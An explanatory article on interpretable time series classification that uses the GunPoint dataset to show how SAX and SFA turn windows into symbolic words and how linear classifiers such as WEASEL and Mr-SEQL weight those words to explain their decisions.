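# Explaining time series classification with symbolic words

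## What should an explanation of a time series classification tell us?

A time series is a list of numbers measured in time order, such as a heart trace, the power demand of a freezer or the position of a hand from one video frame to the next. Time series classification assigns each series to one of several known classes. A classifier is a program that learns to do this from examples whose classes people already know. Many of the most accurate classifiers are large ensembles or neural networks, and it is hard to find out why they put a series in a particular class. One more readable family of methods turns short stretches of the series into words of a few letters, counts the words and gives each one a weight, so that a person can trace a decision back to the words behind it.

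### The task and its benchmark

Papers on explanation often use a small dataset called GunPoint, which Chotirat Ann Ratanamahatana and Eamonn Keogh made in 2003 with two actors, a woman and a man. According to the documentation of *load_gunpoint* in the Python library pyts, in one class the actor draws a replica gun from a hip holster, aims at a target for about a second, returns the gun to the holster and lets the hand drop. In the other class the actor makes the same movement with just an index finger. Ratanamahatana and Keogh tracked the centre of the right hand and kept its horizontal position, which gives 150 numbers for each performance. The classifier has to label each series Gun or Point from those numbers alone.

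Each series has been z-normalised, which shifts and rescales its values to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so the values do not show how far the actor stood from the camera. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) explain why in *The UCR Time Series Archive* by imagining a second filming session. If the camera had zoomed in a little, or the woman had worn higher heels, the raw values would have changed and a classifier that relied on them would have failed, although the movement was the same.

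GunPoint has 200 series in two fixed groups. The 50 training series, with their class labels, serve to fit the classifier. The other 150 form the test set and play no part in the fitting; accuracy is the share of them that the classifier assigns correctly. (A program that merely stored the training series would get all of those right, which is why nobody counts them.)

The dataset belongs to the UCR archive, a public collection that Keogh and a colleague started at the University of California, Riverside, in 2002. The archive grew from 16 datasets to 128 in 2018, each with a fixed split into training and test series. Most published comparisons of classifiers use it. It also includes data that weren't recorded over time, such as the outlines of leaves and the spectra of coffee samples. These are also ordered lists of numbers, so the same programs can process them.

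A good score on the archive does not always show that a classifier can solve a real problem. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, traced all 128 datasets to their origins and judged that 52 pose no real prediction problem. In 41 the test set is not independent of the training set, and for 65 more the information needed to check this is missing. One dataset comes from a study of whether airway pressure reveals internal bleeding in pigs, but the task in the archive's version is to identify which of 52 pigs produced the trace. Even a good explanation of that classifier would teach a vet about the individual pigs and nothing about bleeding. GunPoint fails both checks because the archive's curators staged it as a test for algorithms and all 200 series come from one session with the same two people. High accuracy on it is therefore poor evidence that a program could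 recognise a drawn gun anywhere else. It remains useful for studying explanations because the recorded event is simple and well documented, so people can compare a highlighted stretch with what the hand was doing.

### What a person may want to know

Le Nguyen, Gsponer and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Time Series Classification using Linear Models and Multi-resolution Multi-domain Symbolic Representations*, give the example of an athlete who performs an exercise while wearing a motion sensor. If the program classes the attempt as incorrect, the athlete needs to know which part of the movement to correct. This requires a local explanation, which concerns a single series and the decision about it. The coach may also want to know what distinguishes bad attempts from good ones in general, which requires a global explanation. A global explanation describes the overall behaviour of a model,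 according to the definition that *INSIGHTS* (2026) takes from earlier work.

Neither is much use unless the person who asked can interpret it. "Points 105 to 125 mattered" gives only a location. The athlete, or anyone studying GunPoint, will also want to know whether the series rises, falls or dips there, and what movement would produce that shape.

Averaging many local explanations can give a poor global explanation of a time series classifier. The same event may occur early in one series and late in another, so averaging by position spreads its importance over many time points. *INSIGHTS* notes that such averaging can blur effects that depend on an event or its context.

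### Why the nearest match is not enough

The standard baseline on the archive is the one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares a new series with every training series and copies the class of the closest. The simplest version measures closeness by Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two series at each point. This version works well on GunPoint, where *Time Series Shapelets* (Ye and Keogh, 2009) reports an accuracy of 91.3%, or 137 of the 150 test series.

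As an explanation, though, the method offers only the matching series and its distance. That distance is computed from all 150 points, including the long middle stretch in which the arm is raised and still in both classes, so two series can be close mostly because of a part that does not separate the classes. Ye and Keogh illustrate the problem with the leaves of stinging nettle and a plant often mistaken for it. The leaves have similar outlines, but Ye and Keogh found that the stem meets the leaf at a different angle. When they turned the outlines into series, nearest-neighbour classifiers did not do significantly better than guessing, because insect bites and varying stem lengths obscured that small difference. Their remedy was the shapelet, a short piece of a series whose presence or absence best separates the classes. For the nettle, the shapelet shows that the stem joins the leaf at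 almost 90 degrees, which a botanist can check.

A nearest neighbour classification can be partly explained by splitting the distances into one term per time point. Let x be the new series, g the closest Gun example and p the closest Point example. The classifier chooses Gun when the sum of the terms (xᵢ − pᵢ)² − (xᵢ − gᵢ)² over all 150 points is positive, and the largest terms mark the moments that favoured Gun. But these terms only compare x with two particular recordings. If a closer example were added to the training set, every term could change, although the movement in x would be the same. The terms also don't give a pattern that holds for the whole class.

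### A score that comes apart

A linear classifier is easier to take apart. It describes each series by a fixed list of numbers, the features x₁ to x_d, and computes

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Each w is a weight that the program learns from the training series and then uses unchanged for every new one. The intercept b is the score when all the features are zero. With two classes, the program chooses between them by checking whether the score is above or below a threshold. The threshold is usually zero, since adjusting the intercept has the same effect as moving the threshold. With more classes, the program commonly computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score.

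A feature's contribution is its value multiplied by its weight. The contributions and the intercept add up exactly to the score, so an explanation that lists them all accounts for the whole score.

If the 150 raw values were used as the features, each weight would belong to a fixed position. If an actor began the movement half a second late, the values would shift by about 15 positions (at 30 frames a second) and line up with the wrong weights. Swelam and colleagues point out that many archive series are cut and aligned in advance, which hides this weakness. A recording from daily use would not be so well aligned, so it needs features that do not depend on exactly when something happened.

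Text classification has long had features of that sort. Suppose a shop wants to sort its letters into complaints and orders. A simple program counts how often each word occurs in a letter, ignoring word order, then multiplies each count by a learned weight and adds up the products. The word "refund" moves the score towards complaint, and "deliver" moves it towards order. To explain the result, we can underline the words with the largest products. A time series has no words, so the method has to make them. It slides a window of fixed length along the series, and at each position it simplifies the numbers inside and writes them as a short string of letters. The program then "counts symbolic words as a text model counts terms", as *FERRETS* (2026) puts it. Instead of underlining the words with the largest products, we mark the stretches of the series that produced them. *A Time-Aware Bag-of-Receptive-Fields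 for Interpretable Irregular Time Series Classification* (2026) likewise traces the weights of a linear classifier back to the words and then to their positions in time.

An invented case with three words shows the arithmetic. Positive scores mean Gun, negative scores mean Point, and the intercept is 0.3.

| Word | Weight | Count in this series | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| cba | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 |
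| abd | −0.9 | 2 | −1.8 |
| bbc | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |

The score is 0.3 + 1.2 − 1.8 + 0.5 = 0.2, so the classifier narrowly chooses Gun. The last column is the local explanation, and it shows that "cba" contributed most to the decision while "abd" counted strongly against it. The weights alone are a global explanation, since they apply to every series. The sign of a weight gives the class that the word favours, and Le Nguyen and colleagues take its size as a measure of how decisive the word is. To learn the shape, a person has to work back from the letters to the kind of curve that produces them, because "abd", unlike "refund", has no meaning outside the recipe.

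### Readable models and explanations from outside

A short table like this one is both the explanation and the calculation itself. Such a model is called interpretable by construction. The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, computed separately after the model is finished. *AnchorMoE* (2026) sorts post-hoc methods by how they work: some trace a neural network's output back to the input, some alter parts of the input and record how the output changes, and others train a simpler model to imitate the original. The result is often a saliency map, which colours each time point in the series by its estimated importance.

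*AnchorMoE* objects that all these methods calculate the explanation separately from the prediction, so an external check is needed to confirm that the two agree, and it considers such checks unreliable. *Deep learning for time series classification* (2018) had a related difficulty. It coloured GunPoint series to show which stretches mattered to each of two neural networks, but cautioned that the pictures could not be used to tell which network had found the more informative stretches, because the networks' accuracies were so similar.

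The case for readable models is strong, but it still needs evidence. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper about language processing, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call inherent interpretability "a claim until proven otherwise". Their example is attention, a set of weights inside some neural networks that many researchers took for a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on it. They want models that are said to be inherently interpretable to face the same tests as models that are explained afterwards.

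### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg also separate two standards that people easily run together. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. With a time series, that mostly comes down to whether it agrees with what they know of the subject. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model in fact did. (Work on counterfactual explanations, which present an altered series that would have received a different class, uses the first word in another sense: in *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) it means that the altered series looks realistic.)

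An explanation can meet either standard without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words in a text whenever its answer is right, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions with the program than without it, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how it reached its answers. They conclude that neither people's approval of an explanation nor their performance with it can establish that it is faithful. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, for instance when a judge believes that it shows how a program predicted reoffending.

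A sequel to GunPoint shows how the standards could conflict. In 2018, Dau and colleagues filmed the same two actors again and made a dataset whose classes are the old and new recordings. They tried to reproduce the first session exactly, but acknowledge that a classifier might separate the two by the actors' ageing or by differences in equipment and processing. Suppose a classifier relied on a flicker produced by the newer camera. An explanation that highlighted a slower arm would convince most people but be wrong about the classifier. Highlighting the flicker would look like a mistake because the flicker has no obvious meaning, but it would be more useful because it would expose the classifier's fault.

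An expert's agreement with a highlighted stretch is evidence that the explanation is plausible. Testing whether it is faithful requires examining the model, for example by altering the stretch and measuring how the score changes. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to pass such tests on every input, and they propose grading faithfulness by model, by task or even by individual case. For a linear classifier on word counts, the score can be divided exactly among the words. Assigning the words' contributions to time points is less certain, because each word represents a whole window, neighbouring windows overlap, and a contribution can be divided among the points it covers in more than one way.

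## How does SAX turn a stretch of a series into a word?

SAX (Symbolic Aggregate approXimation) is the older of the two common methods for making words. A first version appeared in 2003, and *Experiencing SAX* (Lin, Keogh and colleagues, 2007) describes the method in full. SAX replaces each group of neighbouring values in a window with their average, then replaces each average with a letter that stands for a range of values. The user must choose the window length, the word length (the number of letters) and the alphabet size beforehand.

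### From eight numbers to four letters

Take a window with the values 1, 3, 3, 5, 7, 9, 7, 5, a word length of 4 and an alphabet size of 4. The program first z-normalises the window, so that every value xⱼ becomes

zⱼ = (xⱼ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean of the window and σ its standard deviation. Here μ is 5. The squared differences from 5 add up to 48, which is 6 per value, so σ is √6, or 2.449.

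Next the program cuts the window into as many equal segments as the word has letters and takes the average of each. This step has its own name, Piecewise Aggregate Approximation (PAA). If a segment holds q values, the average of segment i is

mᵢ = (z₍ᵢ₋₁₎q₊₁ + … + zᵢq) / q

In the example, q is 2. Averaging the raw values first and normalising afterwards gives the same numbers, and the table below follows that order because it is easier to check by hand.

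| Segment | Values | Average | Normalised average | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3 | 2 | −1.225 | a |
| 2 | 3, 5 | 4 | −0.408 | b |
| 3 | 7, 9 | 8 | 1.225 | d |
| 4 | 7, 5 | 6 | 0.408 | c |

SAX assigns letters using breakpoints, the values that separate one letter from the next. It takes them from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and places them so that they divide the area under the curve into equal parts. With α letters, a fraction r/α of the area lies to the left of breakpoint r. The breakpoints are −0.43 and 0.43 for three letters, −0.6745, 0 and 0.6745 for four, and −0.84, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.84 for five. They depend only on the alphabet size, so the program can look them up in a table. An average below the lowest breakpoint gets the letter a, one at or above the lowest breakpoint but below the next gets b, and so on. The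 window in the example starts low, climbs to a peak in its third quarter and then drops part of the way back, so it becomes "abdc".

That reading assumes that "a" is the lowest letter, as it is for Lin and colleagues, but papers differ. In an example from Le Nguyen and colleagues, an average of 0.5325 gets the letter "b" from a four-letter alphabet. This value is in the second-highest range, so "a" must be their highest letter, and they would write the same window as "dcab". *Fast, Interpretable, and Deterministic Time Series Classification With a Bag-of-Receptive-Fields* (Spinnato, Guidotti and colleagues, 2024) uses digits that start from 0 for the lowest range, which would give "0132". Anyone who reads a word from a published explanation should check the order first, since mistaking the highest letter for the lowest turns a peak into a trough.

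When the word length does not divide the window length evenly, Lin and colleagues split single values between neighbouring segments. If ten values fill three segments, each segment holds three and a third values, so the fourth value counts one third towards the first segment and two thirds towards the second.

### What the word leaves out

The word does not depend on the window's level or scale. Adding 100 to every value in the example raises the mean to 105 but leaves the differences from the mean unchanged, so the word is still "abdc". Multiplying every value by 10 instead makes both the differences and the standard deviation ten times larger, so the word is again "abdc".

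It also leaves out how the values change within a segment. Swapping the two values in each segment gives 3, 1, 5, 3, 9, 7, 5, 7. The first segment now falls instead of rising, but the word stays the same because the four averages and the standard deviation haven't changed.

Because the program normalises each window separately, a letter describes a segment only in relation to the rest of its own window. The four normalised averages always add up to zero, so "aaaa" and "dddd" can never occur. In GunPoint, a window that lies entirely within the stretch where the arm is raised gives a word for the small movements of the hand around its aim. Nothing in that word shows that the arm is up. A window has to include part of the lift or the return for the height to leave a trace. (If the hand hardly moves at all, dividing by a tiny standard deviation would magnify the noise, so programs usually treat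 nearly flat windows separately.)

Losing the level and scale is an advantage when they depend on how somebody made the recording, as in the imagined second filming of GunPoint. *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?* (2021) simulates such a change by adding a random number between −1 and 1 to each test series. This would not change the predictions of a nearest-neighbour classifier that normalises each complete series. It also would not change those of any classifier that works on SAX words, since adding a constant to a series does not change its words.

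The same step does harm when level or scale separates the classes. Suppose two models of freezer switch on and off in the same rhythm, but one draws twice as much power. Their SAX words would be identical, so the classifier could not distinguish the freezers with any choice of weights. It would need the power as an additional feature, for instance the mean of each window.

Opinions differ on how often real tasks are like this. Dau and colleagues grant that the absolute height of the hand would help a little with GunPoint, but they believe that normalising is very rarely a mistake, though they give no count. *NP-Free* (2023) takes the opposite view and shows three series from GunPointAgeSpan, a dataset in the same archive. One clearly differs from the other two until normalisation makes all three look alike. This shows that normalising can hide a visible difference, but not that the difference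 had anything to do with the classes.

Losing this information sometimes helps. According to *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks* (2026), the archive's curators normalised the heartbeat dataset ECG200 incorrectly, and the sum of the squared values alone is enough to classify every series. In a correctly normalised series, that sum depends only on the number of points, so it cannot separate series of equal length. A classifier that uses SAX words cannot use this shortcut, so it may score lower on ECG200 than one that does, but its explanation is more likely to be about the heartbeats themselves.

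### A word for every position

The window slides one point at a time, so a series of n points gives n − L + 1 words for a window of length L. With a window of length 32, a GunPoint series of 150 points gives 119 words.

One event usually produces several words as it passes through the window. Imagine a series that stays at 0 and then jumps to 1 for good. With the settings of the example, seven windows contain the jump, and they give these words in order:

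bbbd, bbbd, aacd, aadd, abdd, accc, accc

All seven words describe the same jump, which is near the right edge of the window in the first word and near the left edge in the last. An explanation that lists "aadd" and "abdd" as separate reasons for a decision may well be listing one event twice.

Neighbouring windows share all but one of their points and often give the same word, as the first two and the last two do here. Many programs keep only the first word of each such run, which is called numerosity reduction. It would shorten the list above to five words. Lin and colleagues found that it typically cuts the number of words to a half or a third of the original, and to far less in quiet data. In their recording from a space shuttle, 402 consecutive windows give the word "aabbcc". The program can still recover all 402 positions by starting at the first and sliding the window until the word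 changes.

Dropping repeats changes what a count means. If a series gives "abdc" four times in a row, then "abdd", then "abdc" once more, the count of "abdc" is 2 if repeats are dropped and 5 if they are kept. Dropping them makes the count the number of separate runs, so a one-second pause counts the same as a five-second pause. If repeats are kept, slow stretches add to the count at every position and can outweigh brief events. The algorithm of Spinnato and colleagues counts every window. In *SAX-VSM*, Senin and Malinchik use the training data to choose among different ways of handling repeats, along with values for the other settings. A person who reads that a word occurred three times needs to know whether repeats were dropped.

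### What the three settings do

The window length sets the maximum length of a pattern. A short window captures brief movements and ties each word to a narrow stretch of the series, while a long one can capture a whole lift of the arm but locates it less exactly. The word length determines how much detail survives. A 32-point window is divided into segments of eight points for a four-letter word, or two points for a sixteen-letter word. The alphabet size determines how finely the word distinguishes heights.

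The number of possible words increases rapidly with word length and alphabet size. An alphabet of four letters allows 256 four-letter words and more than four billion sixteen-letter words. Real series use only some of the possible words. Senin and Malinchik generated a million artificial series for each of three simple shapes, cut them into seven-letter words from an alphabet of seven, and found 67,324 different words, about 8% of those possible. Still, as words become more specific, each one appears in fewer training series, so the program has less data for learning its weight.

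Spinnato and colleagues measured some of these effects on 42 datasets. Their classifier combines words of two, four and eight letters from an alphabet of three, taken from windows of many lengths, and reached a median accuracy of 0.82. Without the eight-letter words the median fell by 0.05, and with two-letter words alone it fell by 0.185. Adding sixteen-letter words raised the median by only 0.003 and more than doubled the running time. Long windows mattered less. Limiting windows to 8 points lowered the median by 0.043, and limiting them to 32 points lowered it by 0.001. But most of these datasets have short series, and Spinnato and colleagues kept the longer windows because they expected them to help elsewhere. Since the classifier always combined several resolutions, we also can't tell from these figures how well any single setting would do.

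Other choices work too. Le Nguyen and colleagues saw little benefit in varying all three settings, so they fix the word length at 16 and the alphabet size at 4 and vary only the window. Their shortest window has 16 points, so each segment contains one point and no averaging is needed. Senin and Malinchik search for one good combination by cross-validation, fitting the classifier on part of the training data and checking it on the rest. For a dataset of artificial control charts, they chose a window of 42 points, a word length of 8 and an alphabet size of 4.

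Lin and colleagues recommend an alphabet of five to eight letters, but they had another use in mind. They designed SAX partly for searching large collections, where a program compares the words first and goes back to the raw numbers only when two words are close. For this they defined a distance between words that is never larger than the Euclidean distance between the normalised windows:

distance = √(L/k) × √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_k²)

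L is the window length and k the word length. Each d compares the two letters at one position. It is zero if they are equal or next to each other in the alphabet, and otherwise the gap between their ranges. "abdc" and "cbda" differ at two positions, with a gap of 0.6745 at each, so two eight-point windows with these words must be at least 1.35 apart. The recommended alphabet sizes are a compromise between storage space and how close this lower limit comes to the true distance.

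A linear classifier on word counts ignores the distance between words. It gives "abdc" and "abdd" separate weights, as if they were unrelated, even though a small change to an average near a breakpoint can turn one into the other.

### Why some letters are rarer than others

The breakpoints should make all letters equally frequent if the numbers they divide follow the standard normal distribution. Lin and colleagues supported this assumption with stretches of 128 values from eight datasets, whose normalised values came close to a bell curve. But SAX applies the breakpoints to segment averages, which spread less widely than the individual values.

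Butler and Kazakov (2012), in *Creating a level playing field for all symbols in a discretization*, measured how much averaging reduces the spread of a series. They normalised three artificial series, averaged them in segments of different lengths and recorded the standard deviation of the averages.

| Series | 2 points | 5 points | 10 points | 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random values | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
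| Sine wave | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sine wave with noise | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The first row follows the rule that averaging q independent values divides their standard deviation by √q. For segments of ten points, the averages have a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the breakpoints at ±0.6745 are more than two standard deviations from zero. With an alphabet of four, a and d would then each make up less than 2% of the letters instead of the intended 25%, and nearly every word would consist of b and c.

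This doesn't happen with the slow sine wave, because neighbouring values are almost equal and their average is close to each of them. Its letters are still uneven, but because many of a sine wave's values lie near its highest and lowest points. With four letters, a and d would each appear about 34% of the time.

Real series fall in between. Butler and Kazakov tested twelve, using segments of 20 points, and found that the standard deviation of the segment averages ranged from 0.07 for a heart rate recorded after an epileptic seizure to 0.99 for an exchange rate. The averages shrank less in series that more strongly resembled themselves a few steps later, with a correlation of 0.95 across the twelve series. Butler and Kazakov propose normalising the averages again before assigning letters. In 80 of 96 comparisons, this made the letter frequencies at least as close to equal as they were before.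 It made little difference to the exchange rate's letter frequencies and sometimes made them less even. The averages also shrink in classifiers, but these exact figures do not apply because classifiers normalise every window, whereas Butler and Kazakov normalised each series once as a whole.

Combettes (2023), in *ASTRIDE*, tested the segment averages of 86 datasets from the UCR archive for normality, and all 86 failed. But on datasets this large, such a test detects departures from normality far too small to matter, and it does not measure how unevenly the letters are distributed.

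The words remain valid when some letters occur more often than others, because the breakpoints are the same for every series and "abdc" stands for the same range of shapes wherever it occurs. The drawback is that some letters rarely appear, so an alphabet of four may in practice offer only two common choices. The letter "a" means that the segment's average lies more than 0.6745 standard deviations below the mean of its window, not that it falls in the lowest quarter of the data.

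### Variants that keep more of the shape

Several SAX variants keep some of the information that averaging removes. Extended SAX (ESAX) describes each segment by its minimum and maximum as well as its mean. This captures brief spikes that the mean would hide, but it requires three letters per segment.

1d-SAX fits a straight line to each segment and sorts the line's average level and slope into separate bins. One symbol stands for each pair of bins, so three levels and three slopes need nine symbols. The original example and the version with swapped values now get different words, because the swap changes the sign of every segment's slope. The breakpoints for the slopes again come from a normal distribution. According to the documentation of the Python library tslearn, its standard deviation is √(0.03/q) for segments of q points, so longer segments reach the outer bins with gentler slopes.

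It is doubtful that the slopes improve classification. *1d-SAX*, the paper that introduced the variant, reports better results than SAX for the same amount of stored information, especially under strong compression. In *Symbolic representation for time series*, Combettes, Truong and Oudre compared the two on 86 datasets with a nearest-neighbour classifier and found no significant difference at any of five storage limits, though SAX ranked slightly higher at all five. Both methods had nine symbols in that comparison. SAX used all nine for levels, while 1d-SAX combined three levels with three slopes. Neither result comes from a classifier that counts words in sliding windows. In those words, successive letters can already show a rise, as "abd" does in "abdc".

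Another approach moves the segment boundaries. Combettes gives the example of a spectrum of 448 points with two separate peaks, near points 280 and 330. Cut into four equal parts, it becomes 1131, where the single 3 covers both peaks. His method, ASTRIDE, places the boundaries where the training series tend to change level and gives 1230, with a separate digit for each peak. ASTRIDE did better than SAX and 1d-SAX on the 86 datasets, but it also used a different distance between words, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the boundaries alone. ASTRIDE puts the boundaries at the same positions in every series, which suits spectra but would not suit recordings in which the same movement can begin at any moment.

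## How does SFA make words from frequencies, and can people read them?

SFA (Symbolic Fourier Approximation) describes a window by the waves that add up to it, whereas SAX uses the averages of the window's segments. Several well-known classifiers count and weight SFA words, as they could SAX words, but SFA words are harder to interpret.

### A window as a sum of waves

Any window of L numbers is equal to its mean plus a set of waves. One completes a single cycle within the window, the next completes two cycles, and so on up to L/2. The discrete Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave the window contains. For the wave with k cycles, it multiplies the values x₁ to x_L by a cosine and a sine with k cycles and adds up the products:

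real part = x₁ cos 0 + x₂ cos θ + x₃ cos 2θ + … + x_L cos (L − 1)θ

imaginary part = −(x₁ sin 0 + x₂ sin θ + x₃ sin 2θ + … + x_L sin (L − 1)θ)

Here θ is 360° × k/L. Each wave needs two numbers because it has a size and its peak can fall anywhere in the cycle. The two numbers together form the Fourier coefficient, a complex number in which i marks the imaginary part.

For the window 1, 3, 3, 5, 7, 9, 7, 5 and a single cycle, θ is 45° and the real part is

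1 + 3(0.707) + 3(0) − 5(0.707) − 7 − 9(0.707) + 7(0) + 5(0.707) = −10.24

The imaginary part is 8.24, so the first coefficient after the mean is −10.24 + 8.24i. The second is −2 − 2i. To get the wave back from a coefficient, the program calculates 2/L × (real part × cosine − imaginary part × sine) at each position. The table shows how closely the mean and the first two waves follow the window.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
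|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Mean and first wave | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 7.6 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Mean and two waves | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 8.8 | 7.6 | 4.1 |

The first wave accounts for 90% of the window's variance and the second for 4%. Adding the third and fourth waves would restore the window exactly, so the loss comes from leaving waves out, not from the transform itself. Basic SFA keeps only the slowest waves because the fast ones typically represent dropouts or noise, according to *Bake off redux* (2023), a review of time series classifiers.

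### From waves to letters

SFA first divides the window by its standard deviation. It then calculates the first few Fourier coefficients and splits each into its real and imaginary parts, so a four-letter word needs two coefficients. Finally, it replaces each part with a letter.

SAX takes its breakpoints from the normal distribution, but SFA learns them from the training data, separately for each position in the word. With an alphabet of four, SFA collects the real part of the first wave from every training window, sorts these numbers and places the breakpoints so that each letter covers a quarter of them. It does the same for the imaginary part of the first wave, then for both parts of the second wave. GunPoint's 50 training series have 5,950 windows of length 32, so each letter would cover about 1,490 of them at every position. In SAX words, some letters are often more common than others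 at a given position.

The breakpoints in this table are invented. The standard deviation of the example window is 2.449.

| Position in the word | Value | Divided by 2.449 | Breakpoints | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: first wave, real part | −10.24 | −4.18 | −2.5, 0, 2.5 | a |
| 2: first wave, imaginary part | 8.24 | 3.37 | −2, 0, 2 | d |
| 3: second wave, real part | −2 | −0.82 | −1, 0, 1 | b |
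| 4: second wave, imaginary part | −2 | −0.82 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | a |

The window becomes "adba". The last two numbers are equal but get different letters. The two a's also differ in meaning, since the first stands for a value below −2.5 and the last for a value below −0.5. A word's meaning also depends on the model. Adding recordings to the training set may move the breakpoints, and "adba" may then stand for different curves.

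Le Nguyen and colleagues give the example "dabb", in which the first b covers values from 0.64 to 1.34 and the second from −0.59 to 1.55. This doesn't affect a program that counts only whole words. Their classifier, Mr-SEQL, also looks for parts of words, so it would otherwise treat the two b's as the same feature. Mr-SEQL therefore gives each position its own alphabet and writes the word as d₁a₂b₃b₄.

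Unlike SAX, SFA can include letters for a window's level, which the coefficient for zero cycles measures. A program can also drop this coefficient to ignore the level, as SAX does. *The BOSS is concerned with time series classification* recommends a common baseline for heartbeats, but points out that the pitch of a bird's call can identify the species. Keeping the coefficient would still not separate two freezers when one draws exactly twice the power of the other, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the doubling.

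### Where the classifiers get their words and weights

Like SAX, SFA began as a tool for searching large collections. In *SFA*, Schäfer and Högqvist (2012) wanted words that a program could lengthen without recalculating the existing letters. Each Fourier coefficient is calculated from the whole window, so the first two letters of an SFA word roughly describe all of it, and further letters add detail. In a four-letter SAX word, by contrast, the first two letters describe only the first half of the window.

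BOSS (Bag-of-SFA-Symbols) was an early classifier built on these words. It slides a window along the series, turns each window into a word, drops immediate repeats and counts the remaining words. To compare a new series with a training series, it adds up the squared differences between their word counts, skipping words that the new series lacks. Schäfer reasons that a word may be missing simply because noise has distorted a pattern. BOSS gives the new series the class of the nearest training series, and the full classifier combines several models with different window lengths. BOSS doesn't learn word weights, so its decisions can be explained only by comparing the new series with particular training examples.

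WEASEL (Word ExtrAction for time SEries cLassification) learns weights. In *Fast and Accurate Time Series Classification with WEASEL*, Schäfer and Leser (2017) also changed how the words are made, so that the class labels influence them. WEASEL ranks the real and imaginary parts of the Fourier coefficients by their F-value, the variance between the classes divided by the variance within them, and keeps the highest-ranked parts rather than the slowest waves.

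WEASEL then places the breakpoints where they best separate the classes, as measured by information gain, which is the fall in entropy after a split. Entropy measures how mixed the labels are. It is 1 for two equally common classes and 0 when only one class is present. Suppose four Gun and four Point windows are sorted by one of their Fourier values, and a breakpoint leaves all four Gun windows and one Point window on its left. The entropy is 0.72 on the left and 0 on the right. The average, weighted by the number of windows, is 0.45, down from 1 before the split, so the information gain is 0.55. WEASEL repeats this within each part until it has four bins.

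It makes words for many window lengths and labels each word with its length. It also counts pairs of successive words, which preserves a little of their order. It then uses a chi-squared test to remove words that are unlikely to help. The test compares how often a word occurs in each class with how often it would occur if the class made no difference. Finally, it weights the remaining words using logistic regression, a standard linear classifier.

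Schäfer and Leser illustrate this with GunPoint. With ordinary SFA and a window of 25 points, the words were spread evenly over both classes. With WEASEL's method, the word "db" occurred only in the Point example, and logistic regression gave it a large weight. Explaining this word requires saying which Fourier values its two letters stand for. In their GunPoint example, Schäfer and Leser show the selection of an imaginary part with an F-value of 1.5 and a real part with an F-value of 0.6. They say that an F-value near or below 1 means the class averages do not differ. A letter may therefore appear in a heavily weighted word even though its Fourier value hardly separates the classes on its own.

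WEASEL 2.0 makes many more words than its predecessor, but much cruder ones. A breakpoint fitted closely to the classes can give two almost identical windows different words, so *WEASEL 2.0* (Schäfer and Leser, 2023) instead chooses the Fourier values with the largest variance and cuts the alphabet to two letters. Words have seven or eight letters, which allows at most 256 different words per setting. The program draws 50 to 150 settings at random and applies each to both the series and the differences between neighbouring values, producing roughly 25,000 to 77,000 word counts. Ridge regression, which fits a linear score while penalising large weights, then uses these counts to classify the series.

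In *Revisiting WEASEL 2.0*, Higgins, Carrigan and colleagues (2026) repeated the evaluation on 114 datasets and obtained a mean accuracy of 0.865, compared with the published 0.863. They also changed parts of the method and tested the changes on 22 datasets. Fitting the weights by stochastic gradient descent instead lowered the mean accuracy by 6.9 percentage points. Replacing the raw counts with tf-idf values, which play down words that occur in most series, lowered it by 0.8 points. Keeping the raw counts also makes explanation easier, because each count is the number of windows that produced the word.

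Dilation also makes WEASEL 2.0's words harder to locate in the series. With a dilation of 2, a window takes every second value, so eight values span 15 points. To do this, the program puts all the odd-numbered points first, then all the even-numbered ones, and slides an ordinary window along the reordered series. A few windows include points from both groups, combining points from near the end of the original series with points from near its start. In a GunPoint series, 7 of the 143 windows do this. Schäfer and Leser expect such windows to have hardly any impact in long series, but an explanation should leave them out or mark them because they don't correspond to any movement of the hand.

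*Multivariate Time Series Classification with WEASEL+MUSE* (Schäfer and Leser, 2017) describes a method for series with several channels, such as the three coordinates of a hand. WEASEL+MUSE learns separate breakpoints for each channel and labels every word with its channel and window length. The feature "3_15_ad" is the word "ad" from a 15-point window on the third channel. Words from all channels go through one chi-squared test and one logistic regression, so a person can compare their weights directly and see which sensor mattered. The counts do not show whether two words from different channels occurred at the same moment. WEASEL+MUSE also makes words from the changes between neighbouring values, but Schäfer and Leser define these changes as absolute differences, so these words cannot distinguish a rise from an equally steep fall.

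### Locating a word and reading it

An SFA word is as easy to locate as a SAX word, except in the few windows that straddle a seam. The program can trace the word to the window that produced it and colour that stretch according to the word's weight. Le Nguyen and colleagues accept that this works for both kinds of word, but they displayed only SAX words because they knew of no good way to show people the effect of a feature that describes frequencies. In *MrSQM*, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2021) present a faster successor to Mr-SEQL that can also use either kind. They mention such colouring as a benefit of its linear classifier and do not restrict it to SAX. Spinnato and colleagues count Mr-SEQL and MrSQM as interpretable only when they run without SFA.

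Both positions are reasonable because they concern different demands on an explanation. A coloured stretch shows the location, but for an athlete to learn what to correct, the word must also stand for a recognisable shape.

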